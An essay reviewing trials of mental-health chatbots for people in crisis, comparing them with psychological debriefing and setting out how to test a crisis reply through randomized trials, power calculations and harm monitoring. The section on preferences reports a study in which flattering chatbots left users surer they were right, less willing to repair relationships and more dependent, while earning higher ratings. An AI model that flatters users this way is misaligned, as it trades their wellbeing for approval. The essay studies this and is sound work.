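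Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to ChatMind (a therapy app), ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention for three weeks. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved more than the group with no intervention, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. On a second depression scale the differences were only 0.25 and 0.12. Those differences could be due to chance, as could the differences in anxiety and well-being. Because the two depression scales gave different results, the more favourable PHQ-9 result needs to be replicated.

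ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT on any measure. Participants had to talk to their chatbot three times a week, which is unlike turning to one in a crisis, and the researchers did not follow them beyond the three weeks. The researchers also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment to reduce the risk of distress. That was reasonable in a pilot, but it kept out many of the people whose reactions matter most here.

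Shoshani (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, compared a chatbot called Kai with group therapy and a waiting list among distressed university students. HCPLive reports that among students who began with clinical anxiety, 57.9 percent of those in the Kai group no longer had it afterwards, compared with 14.4 percent after group therapy and 9.8 percent on the waiting list. Group therapy did only slightly better than the waiting list on this measure, so Kai's advantage over group therapy is weaker evidence than it seems. PTSD symptoms did not differ between the groups. Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the chatbot.

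Kai has a human support team on call at all hours, and according to EurekAlert! the software alerts the team when it detects acute distress. Any benefit to students in crisis may therefore have come from the team.

The first well-known trial tested Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that symptoms fell by 51 percent among users with major depression. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) adds that people used Therabot for about six hours on average and felt a bond with it similar to what patients report with a human therapist.

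The 51 percent figure compares people before and after using Therabot. In the trial, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues assigned 210 adults to Therabot or a waiting list. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points with Therabot and by 4.2 points on the waiting list, so people improved about half as much without the chatbot. The 3.7-point difference is still a large effect. But the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal. According to Crisis Now, Therabot would attempt crisis intervention when a chat looked dangerous, but everyone with access to Therabot had that feature, so the trial could not test it separately.

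Therabot's benefit would have looked about twice as large without a waiting list for comparison. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Slingshot AI, followed 299 users of the company's chatbot in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, but had no comparison group. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks. In the Amsterdam debriefing trial, symptoms fell by 0.74 standard deviations among people who had no debriefing. The two groups had different problems, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the Amsterdam result shows how large an apparent effect can be without treatment. Hull and colleagues also classed 57 percent of their users as non-responding, which isn't visible in the average.

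### When people prefer what does not help

In the debriefing trials, satisfaction had little to do with how people fared. Experiments with chatbots have found that people can even prefer the reply with the worse effect.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people on conflicts in personal relationships. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not flatter them. The flattered participants became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

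A developer that trained its chatbot on those ratings would make it more flattering. The researchers measured what participants intended to do, not what they later did, so the experiments don't show what happened to anyone's relationships, and some relationships are better left unrepaired. The participants also weren't in crisis, but conflict with someone close is a common trigger for one. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, and for 40 percent of them the trigger was this kind of conflict. One woman's only support was her boyfriend, the person she was having problems with. Someone in that position could easily prefer a reply that leaves them more alone.

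A similar question is whether longer use makes people dependent on a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to protect against loneliness and dependence at first, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

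People usually quote the finding that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, depended on it more, and socialized less. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to ChatGPT more. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

Angelucci and colleagues randomly extended some women's access to the app after three months. The extension raised total use by 39 percent but produced no further benefit. Fewer than one in ten women were still using the app at six months, yet most of the gains lasted, perhaps because the women had kept up habits such as better sleep routines. A company that judged the app by how often people came back would have wrongly thought it was failing. The women who improved most were not the heaviest users.

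A change of mood during a conversation can overstate how much a chatbot helped. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial with 45 students, tested a chatbot that teaches mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people with overwhelming emotions. The students' messages became more positive with this chatbot than with a general one (a shift of 4.28 against 1.59, a difference of almost one standard deviation). The groups differed less clearly on questionnaires about mindfulness and control of emotions. With about 15 students in each group, the trial could have missed a real benefit, but anyone judging by the transcripts alone would have seen a much stronger effect than the questionnaires showed.

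Some studies have measured approval instead of an outcome. In *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025) had 20 psychology professionals play a user in distress and then rate the chatbot. They gave an average of 5.93 out of 7 to the statement that they could calm their emotions after chatting with it. The researchers concluded that the chatbot could provide effective "therapeutic intervention" to a large number of people with suicidal thoughts, although none of the raters had taken part as a suicidal user.

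### What happens to people in crisis

Most of what we know comes from people's own accounts. Ajmani and colleagues recruited 53 adults through Mental Health America, a charity, in May and June 2025, and asked each to describe their most memorable crisis conversation with a chatbot. Four had been actively suicidal, and the rest overwhelmed in other ways. Seventy-nine percent were satisfied with the conversation. A third said they had feared that other people would judge them, and a quarter said they had not wanted to be a burden.

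After the conversation, 22 percent used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20 percent sought professional care and 18 percent talked to someone they knew. Another 16 percent went to sleep, which may sometimes be the best thing to do late at night. One person called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" to a therapist's office hours. These accounts are good reason to think a chatbot can help some people get through a night. But a survey about memorable conversations is unlikely to reach people whose conversations went worst, and those who sought professional care might have done so without the chatbot.

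The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a study in which 3 percent of users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported that their suicidal thoughts had stopped. The same difficulty applies to this figure. These users may be right that Replika was the cause, but many of the emergency workers who credited debriefing with their recovery were probably just as sincere.

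Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) came closer to measuring outcomes in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. They screened 1,274 users of Sona, a mental health chatbot, and 214 reported some thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Of the 130 who answered again a month later, 67 (52 percent) no longer reported such thoughts. Regression to the mean could explain much of that change, and the other 84 people did not answer. The study also had no comparison group and was not designed to test whether Sona worked, so it would be misleading for a company to present the 52 percent as a success rate.

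The study did test whether human clinicians could step in. They tried to reach flagged users within about 11 minutes on average, but in the first phase they reached only 25 of 81 people by telephone. After the team added text messages, they reached 73 of 172. Of the 56 people whom clinicians never reached in the first phase, 48 still had at least one more conversation with the chatbot, Sona.

In the most serious case, the alert system flagged a user at the start, but the user did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later the system flagged the same user again. This time the user answered by text and disclosed current suicidal thoughts and a plan, and the clinician arranged for someone to check on the user in person.

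As of late 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned people in acute crisis to receive or not receive stabilization from a generative chatbot, such as grounding or de-escalation, and then followed how they fared. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers written up to December 2025. Twenty of them only audited chatbots' replies, and the review called for research on short- and long-term clinical outcomes.

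Such a trial would be possible. *Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* assigned 51 teenagers with recent suicidal thoughts to one of three types of single session. One group planned by text chat what they would do in a crisis. According to the registry entry on Syfrah, a trained therapist typed the replies, and the researchers measured suicidal thoughts again about two weeks later. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that the teenagers who used chat were more satisfied than those who met a therapist in person. With about 17 people in each group, the trial was too small to show which session worked best, and results from a human therapist might not apply to software.

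### Do people contact the crisis line?

None of the 53 people in the survey by Ajmani and colleagues said they had contacted a helpline after the conversation, even when the chatbot had recommended one. If 6 percent of such users contacted a helpline, a sample of 53 would include none of them only about one time in 25, so the true rate is probably lower. But the survey did not count how many people had seen a helpline number, and most respondents were not suicidal. More than half had never tried a helpline in any crisis. One person went to sleep after getting frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

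Referrals fail elsewhere too. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line, and that many miss follow-up appointments after leaving an emergency department. Efforts to encourage people to seek help have improved their attitudes to it but not, on average, their behaviour. Because refusal is so common, Nepal and colleagues tested what chatbots do after a user refuses. In 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every referral, up to ten times.

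Every chatbot made a referral, nearly always in its first reply. After that they behaved very differently. The table shows five of them.

| Chatbot | Conversations still containing a referral after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that urged outside help | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 96.7% | 11.0% |
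| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.6% | 97.0% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 43.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 2.6% | 100% |

Gemini kept giving referrals but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude nearly always stopped giving referrals after the user refused once, and kept asking about safety. The chatbots that stopped giving referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a model, the newer one stopped sooner, but they couldn't tell why. Perhaps users dislike repeated referrals, and training on users' reactions has made these referrals less common.

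Nobody has shown whether users do better when a chatbot keeps urging them to seek help or when it accepts their refusal. Repeating a helpline number ten times might drive someone away from the only conversation they are willing to have, but accepting the refusal might leave them with only the chatbot to talk to. The chatbot could also ask what is stopping them from seeking help, but chatbots did so in only 2 percent of the replies that urged users to seek it.

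There is some evidence for this third option from before generative chatbots. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, studied users of Koko, a peer support app, whose posts the software had classified as signs of a crisis. Everyone received crisis referrals, and a random half also received a short automated exchange about what might stop them from using the referrals. Among those who answered a follow-up, the exchange increased the use of crisis services by 23 percent. This is the nearest thing to a trial of an automated crisis behaviour on people who seem to have needed it, and it measured what users did after leaving the conversation. But fewer than half of the users answered the follow-up, the outcome was self-reported, and contacting a service is only a step towards feeling better.

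Software may also lead people to human care over a longer period. In the Mexican trial, women with the app were 35 percent more likely to have seen a therapist in the previous month. Only four women used the app's own link to outside help, so counting clicks on it would have missed nearly all of the increase. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the app may have made the women's symptoms manageable enough to seek therapy, or made therapy more useful to them. The increase is good evidence that chatbots don't always replace therapists, at least for an app designed around therapy techniques.

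### How far does the comparison with debriefing hold?

Chatbot crisis replies most resemble debriefing in how people came to believe in them. Experts had plausible reasons for both, and the people who received them were mostly satisfied. Both spread before anyone had compared recipients in the relevant group with similar people who went without. By 1995 researchers had compared debriefed and non-debriefed emergency workers, though without randomly assigning them. Even that kind of comparison is hard to find for people in crisis who use chatbots.

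Users can ignore a crisis-line notice, so laws that require one don't take away their choice the way compulsory debriefing did.

Most participants in the debriefing trials were healthy people who had been through something terrible and were likely to recover. Several trials excluded anyone with a known psychiatric disorder, and the Amsterdam trial also excluded people with suicidal thoughts. The results therefore can't show that a steadying reply is useless or harmful to someone who is suicidal. The quality of a reply matters more, for better or worse, when a person is in more danger. It is also less safe to assume that such a person would have recovered anyway, since someone with long-standing depression may not get better in three months. But regression to the mean still makes a chatbot's effect hard to measure, because people tend to turn to one when they feel worst.

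Chatbot users also start the conversation themselves and can close the app at any moment, so the worry about pressure to attend and disclose hardly applies. They can keep talking until they feel calmer and return the next day, so the conversation is less likely to end while their fear is still high.

Chatbot replies also differ from debriefing in content, since a grounding exercise does not ask anyone to retell the event. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich (2025) gave 17 therapists and several chatbots the same two scripted scenarios. The chatbots asked the user to say more about the problem about half as often as the therapists did (3.4 times against 6.6). They made more than twice as many suggestions, and they reassured and taught more. A chatbot that explains and suggests is closer to the educational debriefing in Amsterdam,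 which did no visible harm, than to the emotional debriefing, which may have hurt people who were already highly agitated. However, the therapists in the study saw the lack of questions as a fault, and the chatbots were 2024 models.

These differences make the harm suspected in debriefing less likely when a chatbot gives a short, practical reply. They matter less in a long conversation, because a user who has come to vent may tell the story without being asked. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 44% of people had used the chatbot to vent, a word the researchers trace to "ventilation", the release of feeling that debriefers also hoped for.

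The firefighter who carried the child out of the house told his story once, to seven colleagues and a counsellor. Today he might tell it to a chatbot every night for a month. Each time, the chatbot might acknowledge his feelings and reassure him that nobody could have done more, and he might go to bed a little calmer and rate the conversation as helpful. Someone who broods over a death may get caught in the same loop of reassurance as a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and a chatbot can provide that reassurance every time they ask.

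This kind of rumination may be the closest match to the harm suspected in debriefing, though the harm is conjecture in both cases. Repetition could also help, as it does in therapy for PTSD. The firefighter's nightly conversations might work like that, or they might keep the memory fresh and delay his talking to his wife. It might be impossible to tell which from the transcript of a single night.

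## How can a crisis behaviour be tested before release?

Finding out whether a crisis behaviour helps takes a randomized trial with real users, some of whom may be suicidal. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved by Training* notes that ethical concerns have limited the use of control groups in helpline research, but a control group can still receive help. In at least three trials, researchers randomly decided what people in crisis received, and everyone got at least the ordinary service.

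### Three trials with people in crisis

In 2008 and 2009, the US network of crisis lines then called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline introduced a course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST). Madelyn Gould and colleagues turned the roll-out into an experiment, which they published in 2013. According to the grant record on Grantome, they wanted to find out whether the training was necessary, meaning whether it made the lines more effective.

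Researchers randomly assigned 17 crisis centres to the first, second or third wave of training for counsellors. Every centre was offered the course, so the assignment affected only how long each one waited. Two people from each centre learned to teach the course, then returned to train their colleagues. Listeners who did not know which counsellors had taken the course rated 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people.

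Callers seemed less depressed, less suicidal and less overwhelmed by the end of the call if their counsellor had taken the course than if the counsellor had not. But counsellors who had taken it were no more likely to ask about suicide plans or earlier attempts, and the listeners did not rate their help as more effective overall. LivingWorks (2023), which sells the course and calls the study groundbreaking, quotes the researchers' explanation that the centres' routine training already taught much of the same material.

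The trial's design is more useful for chatbots than its result. The listeners judged callers at the end of the call, which is also when debriefing seemed most effective, so the ratings don't show how callers were doing a week later. The trial also provided less information than its 1,507 calls suggest, because callers to the same centre tend to resemble one another. If differences between centres accounted for 2 percent of the variation in callers' scores (an invented figure), a simple comparison of centres with 89 calls each would need 1 + 88 × 0.02, or about 2.8, times as many calls as a trial that randomized individual callers. The 1,507 calls would then provide about as much information as 550 calls in a trial of that kind. A chatbot company can avoid this loss by randomizing individual users.

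The first trial on the peer support app Koko shows how easily software can assign people to groups at random. Koko already randomly assigned new users to different versions of the app to test features such as its colours. In August and September 2017, Jaroszewski and colleagues used the same tool to assign 39,450 people as they signed up. Of these, 1,580 later wrote a post that the software or its moderators classified as a sign of crisis.

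All 1,580 people saw a list of crisis services. The app also asked the 775 people in the treatment group how likely they were to use one. Those who said "not likely" could tap on a reason, such as not wanting the police called, and read a short answer to it. Five hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among the 652 who answered, 48.9 percent of the treatment group and 39.8 percent of the control group said yes.

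About three-quarters of those who answered said the app had done a good job of helping them, and the two groups' ratings did not differ reliably. A company that tested the exchange by asking for ratings would have concluded that it made no difference. Debriefers who relied on ratings made the opposite mistake and inferred a benefit that wasn't there.

The trial left it unclear why the exchange worked. The researchers designed it to correct misconceptions, but people who read more of the answers were no more likely to contact a service, and the reason people chose most often, "I just want to chat", isn't a misconception. Simply asking people whether they would use a service may have been enough.

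Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, tested a longer exchange on Koko with 374 people aged 18 to 25 whose words on social media suggested a crisis. The control group received a hotline number. The others also spent about a minute listing their triggers, ways of coping and people they could talk to, with pictures of cats for encouragement. Their hopelessness fell more than the control group's, and they were more than twice as likely to report using the resources they were given. But the researchers measured hopelessness only ten minutes later, so we don't know how long the relief lasted.

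### Deciding in advance what would count as failure

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to offer distressed users a grounding exercise like the one in OpenAI's sample reply. The company first writes down how the exercise is meant to work. A frightened person is focused on the threat, and naming things they can see, touch and hear is supposed to shift their attention to the room and calm them within minutes. They should then be more likely to sleep or ring a friend, and less likely to act on an impulse.

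Any part of this could be wrong, so the company also writes down which results would refute it. If users who do the exercise are no calmer ten minutes later than users who got a few kind words, naming objects has no special effect. If they are calmer but no better off a week later, the exercise gives brief relief, which may be worth having but shouldn't be advertised as prevention. If they need to repeat it more and more often, the relief may be making the anxiety worse, as repeated reassurance can.

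The company should also state before the trial that greater distress in the exercise group will count as evidence of harm. Otherwise it could explain the distress away as normal adjustment, as some debriefers did.

Writing down the mechanism also helps the result stay useful after the product is gone. In *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited*, a 2026 editorial in *JMIR Mental Health*, Birk, Kochhar and colleagues ask researchers to look for active ingredients that work across technologies. If attention to the surroundings is the active ingredient, the exercise should do better than an equally long task that occupies the mind differently, such as listing films in alphabetical order. If the two do equally well, distraction is probably enough, and other developers could use that finding whatever model they run.

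### Screening with simulated users and clinicians

The company can look for obvious failures before real users see the exercise. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) proposes a standard pre-clinical phase that would require every model meant for counselling to get through conversations with simulated patients before anyone tested it on people. Developers can simulate far more hours of conversation than actors could role-play. The paper argues that the simulated patients need not be perfectly realistic, because a model that goes along with a simulated delusion could presumably do the same with a real one.

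Failures with simulated users are worth taking seriously, but good results are very weak evidence that a grounding exercise calms people. A simulated user has no heart rate for the exercise to slow, and it will write that it feels calmer if the model playing it predicts that such exercises work.

Clinicians can catch problems that an automated score would miss. *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025) describes artificial users based on clinically validated descriptions of patients. Psychotherapists rated the chatbot's conversations with them on standard scales and answered open-ended questions, which let them raise problems the scales didn't cover.

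The simulated users who test the grounding exercise should include people who need something other than grounding. One has already hurt themselves and needs an ambulance, another is hiding from a violent partner, and a third hears voices, which matters because the exercise asks users to name three sounds. If the chatbot offers the first person a breathing exercise before telling them to call for help, the company should fix that before going any further.

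Research on chatbots often stops at testing prompts without human participants. Birk and colleagues cite a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT's clinical uses in mental health, where 83 percent of the studies did this and only three were controlled trials.

### What to measure, and what to compare it with

The company needs to ask users how they are at least three times, because the answers could point in different directions.

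| When | What to ask | What the answer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes after the offer | How agitated they feel, from 0 to 10 | Whether the exercise calms people at all |
| One week | Suicidal thoughts, sleep, contact with friends or care | Whether the calm led to anything |
| Three months | Suicidal thoughts, self-harm, depression, emergency care, use of the chatbot | Delayed harm and dependence |

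The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, and suicidal thoughts at one week would be sensible. If they test 20 independent outcomes, an exercise that does nothing has a 64 percent chance of appearing to have a significant effect on at least one. The company will be tempted to rely on the ten-minute score because it is the easiest to collect, but psychological first aid also brought relief within the hour without preventing PTSD.

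The report should give the number of people who got worse as well as the average. In one helpline study described in *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved by Training*, suicidal urgency fell in 16 percent of users, stayed the same in 76 percent and seemed to rise in 8 percent. An average would show a slight improvement but not that some users seemed to get worse.

The comparison group should get a brief acknowledgement of their feelings and a referral to a crisis line. Giving them no reply would be cruel and would make the exercise look better than it is, since almost any sympathetic reply is probably better than none. Birk and colleagues recommend comparisons that account for attention and the expectation of being helped. They cite a study in which popular online content, of the sort people find when they look for help, did nearly as well as interventions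 designed by professionals (a difference of less than 0.15 standard deviations). The comparison reply should therefore be as warm as the exercise and take about as long to read, unlike the much shorter comparison in the first Chilean trial of psychological first aid.

Other comparisons answer other questions. Areán, in *Clinical Trails for Generative AI Menal Health Interventions* (the misspellings are in the original), a set of slides on the FDA's website, lists a placebo, a waiting list, human delivery and usual care. A waiting list would show whether the chatbot is better than nothing, and human delivery whether it can match a counsellor. The company in the example has to decide whether to add an exercise to what its chatbot would write anyway, so acknowledgement with referral is the comparison it needs. (Areán, a former official at the National Institute of Mental Health, discloses paid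 work for Slingshot, which makes a mental health chatbot.)

### How many people does the trial need?

Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the size they care about. They also usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. To compare two percentages under these conditions, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

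Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the proportions expected in the two groups, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent power. For the PTSD rates published in the Cardiff burns trial, 9 and 26 percent, this gives 7.85 × (0.0819 + 0.1924) / 0.0289, or about 75 people per group. The Cardiff researchers interviewed 110 patients in total at the end, too few to reliably detect even the large difference they reported. Trials of that size mostly reach significance when chance has exaggerated the difference, which is another reason to doubt that debriefing tripled the rate of PTSD.

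For average scores, the formula is simpler:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the standardized mean difference.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| SMD of 0.5 | 63 |
| 9% against 26% | 75 |
| SMD of 0.2 | 390 |
| 8% against 10% | 3,200 |
| 0.5% against 0.6% | 86,000 |

An SMD of 0.2 is a realistic target for a single exercise, so the company needs about 390 people in each group to answer at one week. If 41 percent answer, as on Koko, it has to enrol about 950 per group, or 1,900 altogether. OpenAI's estimates imply that about 150 ChatGPT users a minute show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the company could enrol 1,900 people in a quarter of an hour if everyone agreed to take part, or in a day if only one in 100 did, but a small start-up might need months.

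Users who decline the exercise make its effect harder to detect. Suppose it lowers distress by 0.5 standard deviations in people who complete it, but only four in ten of those offered it do. The average effect across everyone offered the exercise is then 0.2, and the trial needs 390 people per group instead of 63. The researchers still have to compare everyone offered the exercise with everyone offered the alternative, even if the company wants to count only those who completed it. People who complete it probably differ from the rest. For example, those who can concentrate on naming five objects may have been less distressed to begin with.

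### Harm that affects only some users

An average can also hide harm to a minority of users. In Amsterdam, the apparent harm from emotional debriefing was confined to the quarter of participants who were highly agitated beforehand. Suppose the grounding exercise similarly makes a quarter of users worse by 0.4 standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged. The average harm across all users is then 0.1 standard deviations. Because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, detecting this average takes 16 times as many people as detecting an effect of 0.4, about 1,570 per group instead of 98. A trial with 390 per group would miss the harm about seven times in ten.

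The average effect could even be zero if the other three-quarters of users improved by about 0.13 standard deviations, because their gains would cancel out the harm. The overall result would then not reveal the harm, however many people took part.

The solution is to name the vulnerable group in advance and analyse its results separately. Detecting a harm of 0.4 standard deviations among highly agitated users takes about 98 of them in each trial arm. If they are a quarter of all users, a trial with 390 users per arm will include roughly that many. Analysing them separately would usually reveal the harm, which the average across all users would probably miss.

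The researchers have to choose which groups to examine before they see the results, or a chance finding could mislead them, as it may have in Amsterdam. For the grounding exercise, highly agitated people and people with signs of psychosis are obvious groups to name. The company should also worry about people who end up seeking reassurance every night. It can't define that group by how often they repeat the exercise, since only one arm of the trial is offered it, but it could name users who had several crisis conversations in the month before the trial. Naming a dozen groups would bring back the problem of chance findings.

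### When nothing bad has happened yet

The release should start small, perhaps with 300 users given the exercise. Suppose none of them comes to serious harm. This is good news, but it doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the true risk per person is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. The highest risk that still leaves a 5 percent chance of seeing none is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

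Under the statistical rule of three, finding no cases among 300 people means the risk could still be as high as 1 percent. If 1.5 million people a week were offered the exercise, that would be up to 15,000 people a week. With no cases among 3,000 people, the upper limit falls to 0.1 percent, or 1,500 people a week.

The rule only works if the company would have heard about any harm. If 120 of the 300 users answer the follow-up and the company has no other way of knowing how the rest are, the upper limit is 3/120, or 2.5 percent. Some serious events will also happen whatever the chatbot writes, so once there are any cases, the company has to check whether the exercise group has more of them than the comparison group.

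An independent board should watch for this while the trial is running. It usually consists of clinicians and a statistician who have no stake in the product, and it sees the results for each group before the company does. The company gives the board the power to stop the trial, and they agree beforehand on the rules for doing so. Without such rules, repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If the exercise makes no difference and the board checks five times at the 5 percent level, it has about a 14 percent chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once.

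The board can require less evidence to stop the trial for harm than for benefit, because stopping a harmless exercise by mistake delays the company, whereas continuing a harmful one hurts people. It might pause the trial on fairly weak evidence that more people get worse with the exercise than without it. It might refuse to end the trial early for good results at ten minutes, since the main question is how people are a week later. It would also review every death and suicide attempt individually.

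Birk and colleagues point out that digital mental health trials, unlike drug trials, have no agreed framework for recording harm. They want researchers to define harmful events in advance and specify when someone will step in. They also warn that having a "human in the loop" means little unless researchers describe who that person is, what they can see and what they are authorised to do. If a user answers the one-week questionnaire by disclosing a plan, a named clinician has to be on duty to respond.

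Areán recommends reporting the number needed to harm, which is how many people have to receive an intervention for one extra person to be harmed. If 10 percent of users got worse with the exercise and 8 percent without it, the number would be 1/(0.10 − 0.08), or 50. Detecting that difference takes 3,200 people per group (see the table above), so a trial planned around a small benefit would be far too small. The company could run the trial with 390 per group first and, if the results look acceptable, continue to randomize as it expands the release.

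### Publishing a result nobody wanted

The most likely result may be that the exercise makes no difference. The company would then have little commercial reason to publish, and other developers would go on adding the same exercise to their chatbots. The company should therefore register the trial publicly before starting, and let outside researchers hold the data and publish whatever they find.

A null result from a trial of this size is informative. With 390 people per group, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.14 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so if the estimate is zero, the exercise probably doesn't have an average effect as large as 0.2 standard deviations.

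Testing several replies in one trial would make null results less awkward, because a failed reply would be one result among several and the researchers would still have a paper to publish. For *A crowdsourced megastudy of 12 digital single-session interventions for depression*, published in 2026, researchers collected 66 ideas for ten-minute sessions and randomly assigned 7,505 US adults with raised depressive symptoms to one of 11 of them, an established session or a control condition. A company could run a similar trial of five or six ways to steady a user. The megastudy also shows that researchers can enrol thousands of people online, although its participants were not selected for being in crisis.

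*When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a workshop at OpenAI's office in which Anthropic and Meta also took part. Participants asked how best to evaluate changes to models and products, and how to share the findings without exposing users. Partnership on AI, which brings companies and outside groups together, says the companies still work largely in isolation and that independent evaluation is lacking.

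### Consent and privacy in a crisis

The second Koko trial drew heavy criticism because its participants had agreed only to a privacy policy and terms of service, which hardly anyone reads, especially in a crisis. Stony Brook University, where two of the researchers worked, did not class the project as research on human subjects, because Koko had run the experiment and the university's staff had only analysed anonymized data. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called it unethical to try unproven interventions on people who might be suicidal. Koko's founder, Robert Morris, replied that a separate consent form would have driven many people away from help.

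Both had a point, but the choice of reply and the follow-up are easier to judge separately. A company can send a distressed user a grounding exercise or a short acknowledgement without asking permission, and it can later change the wording without learning anything from the change. If clinicians consider both replies acceptable and nobody knows which is better, choosing between them at random adds no known risk. If only the randomized version were forbidden, users would not be studied, but they would still receive untested replies.

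The company should ask for explicit permission before contacting people later about their suicidal thoughts. It could ask in the app's settings, when users are calm, though people who agree there may differ from those who never open the settings. Or it could ask after a crisis conversation, once the user is safe. Crisis lines already do something similar, and the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's (2022) follow-up guidance includes a sample consent form. Refusing must not affect the help a user receives.

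An ethics committee also has to approve the whole plan before the first user is randomized. In the first Koko trial, Harvard's committee approved the analysis of existing anonymous data. Jaroszewski and colleagues asked whether experiments in health apps should meet a higher standard than those in, say, financial apps, because more of the users may be vulnerable. Experiments on crisis behaviours surely should.

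Follow-up can also reveal a user's crisis to other people. A notification asking about suicidal thoughts might appear on a phone that a teenager shares with a brother, or in front of an abusive partner. The company can word the message neutrally and let the user choose where and when it arrives. Collecting no personal details is the safest approach, but it limits what researchers can analyse. Koko did not record age or gender, so the researchers could not check whether the exchange worked differently for teenagers.

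Morrin and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their transcripts and, ideally, linking these to health records, with names stored separately and strict limits on access. Linked records would show hospital admissions even among people who ignored every message. Researchers testing a single exercise may not need the transcripts. They could link only the date and each person's trial group to the health records, which would reveal much less if the data leaked.

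### Dropout, rare events and changing models

Many people in crisis don't answer follow-up questions. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) reports that 1,085 suicidal callers were assessed during their calls, but only 380 of them (35 percent) were assessed again within the next three weeks. Enrolling more people replaces the lost responses but doesn't remove the bias if those who answer are doing better than those who don't. On Koko, 50.6 percent of the people who didn't answer had been classed as high risk, compared with 45.8 percent of those who did. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as not having used a crisis service, the gap between the groups in crisis service use shrinks from 9.1 percentage points to 4.4.

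The company can pick 100 non-responders at random and try hard to reach them, phoning them and paying them for their time. If they are much like the people who answered, the main result is easier to trust. Interviews are feasible even with people at high risk. Psychiatric News (2025) describes a study in which researchers interviewed suicidal callers to the Lifeline about two weeks after their calls. More than half had been at least somewhat likely to act on their suicidal thoughts when they called. Nearly 72 percent said the call had helped a lot. Interviewers can also ask callers whether they are still suicidal.

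Researchers can also ask people whether they used the care they were referred to. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2014), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 376 suicidal callers and 278 others in crisis, and found that about half of those referred to mental health care had used it. A chatbot trial could compare this proportion between its two groups.

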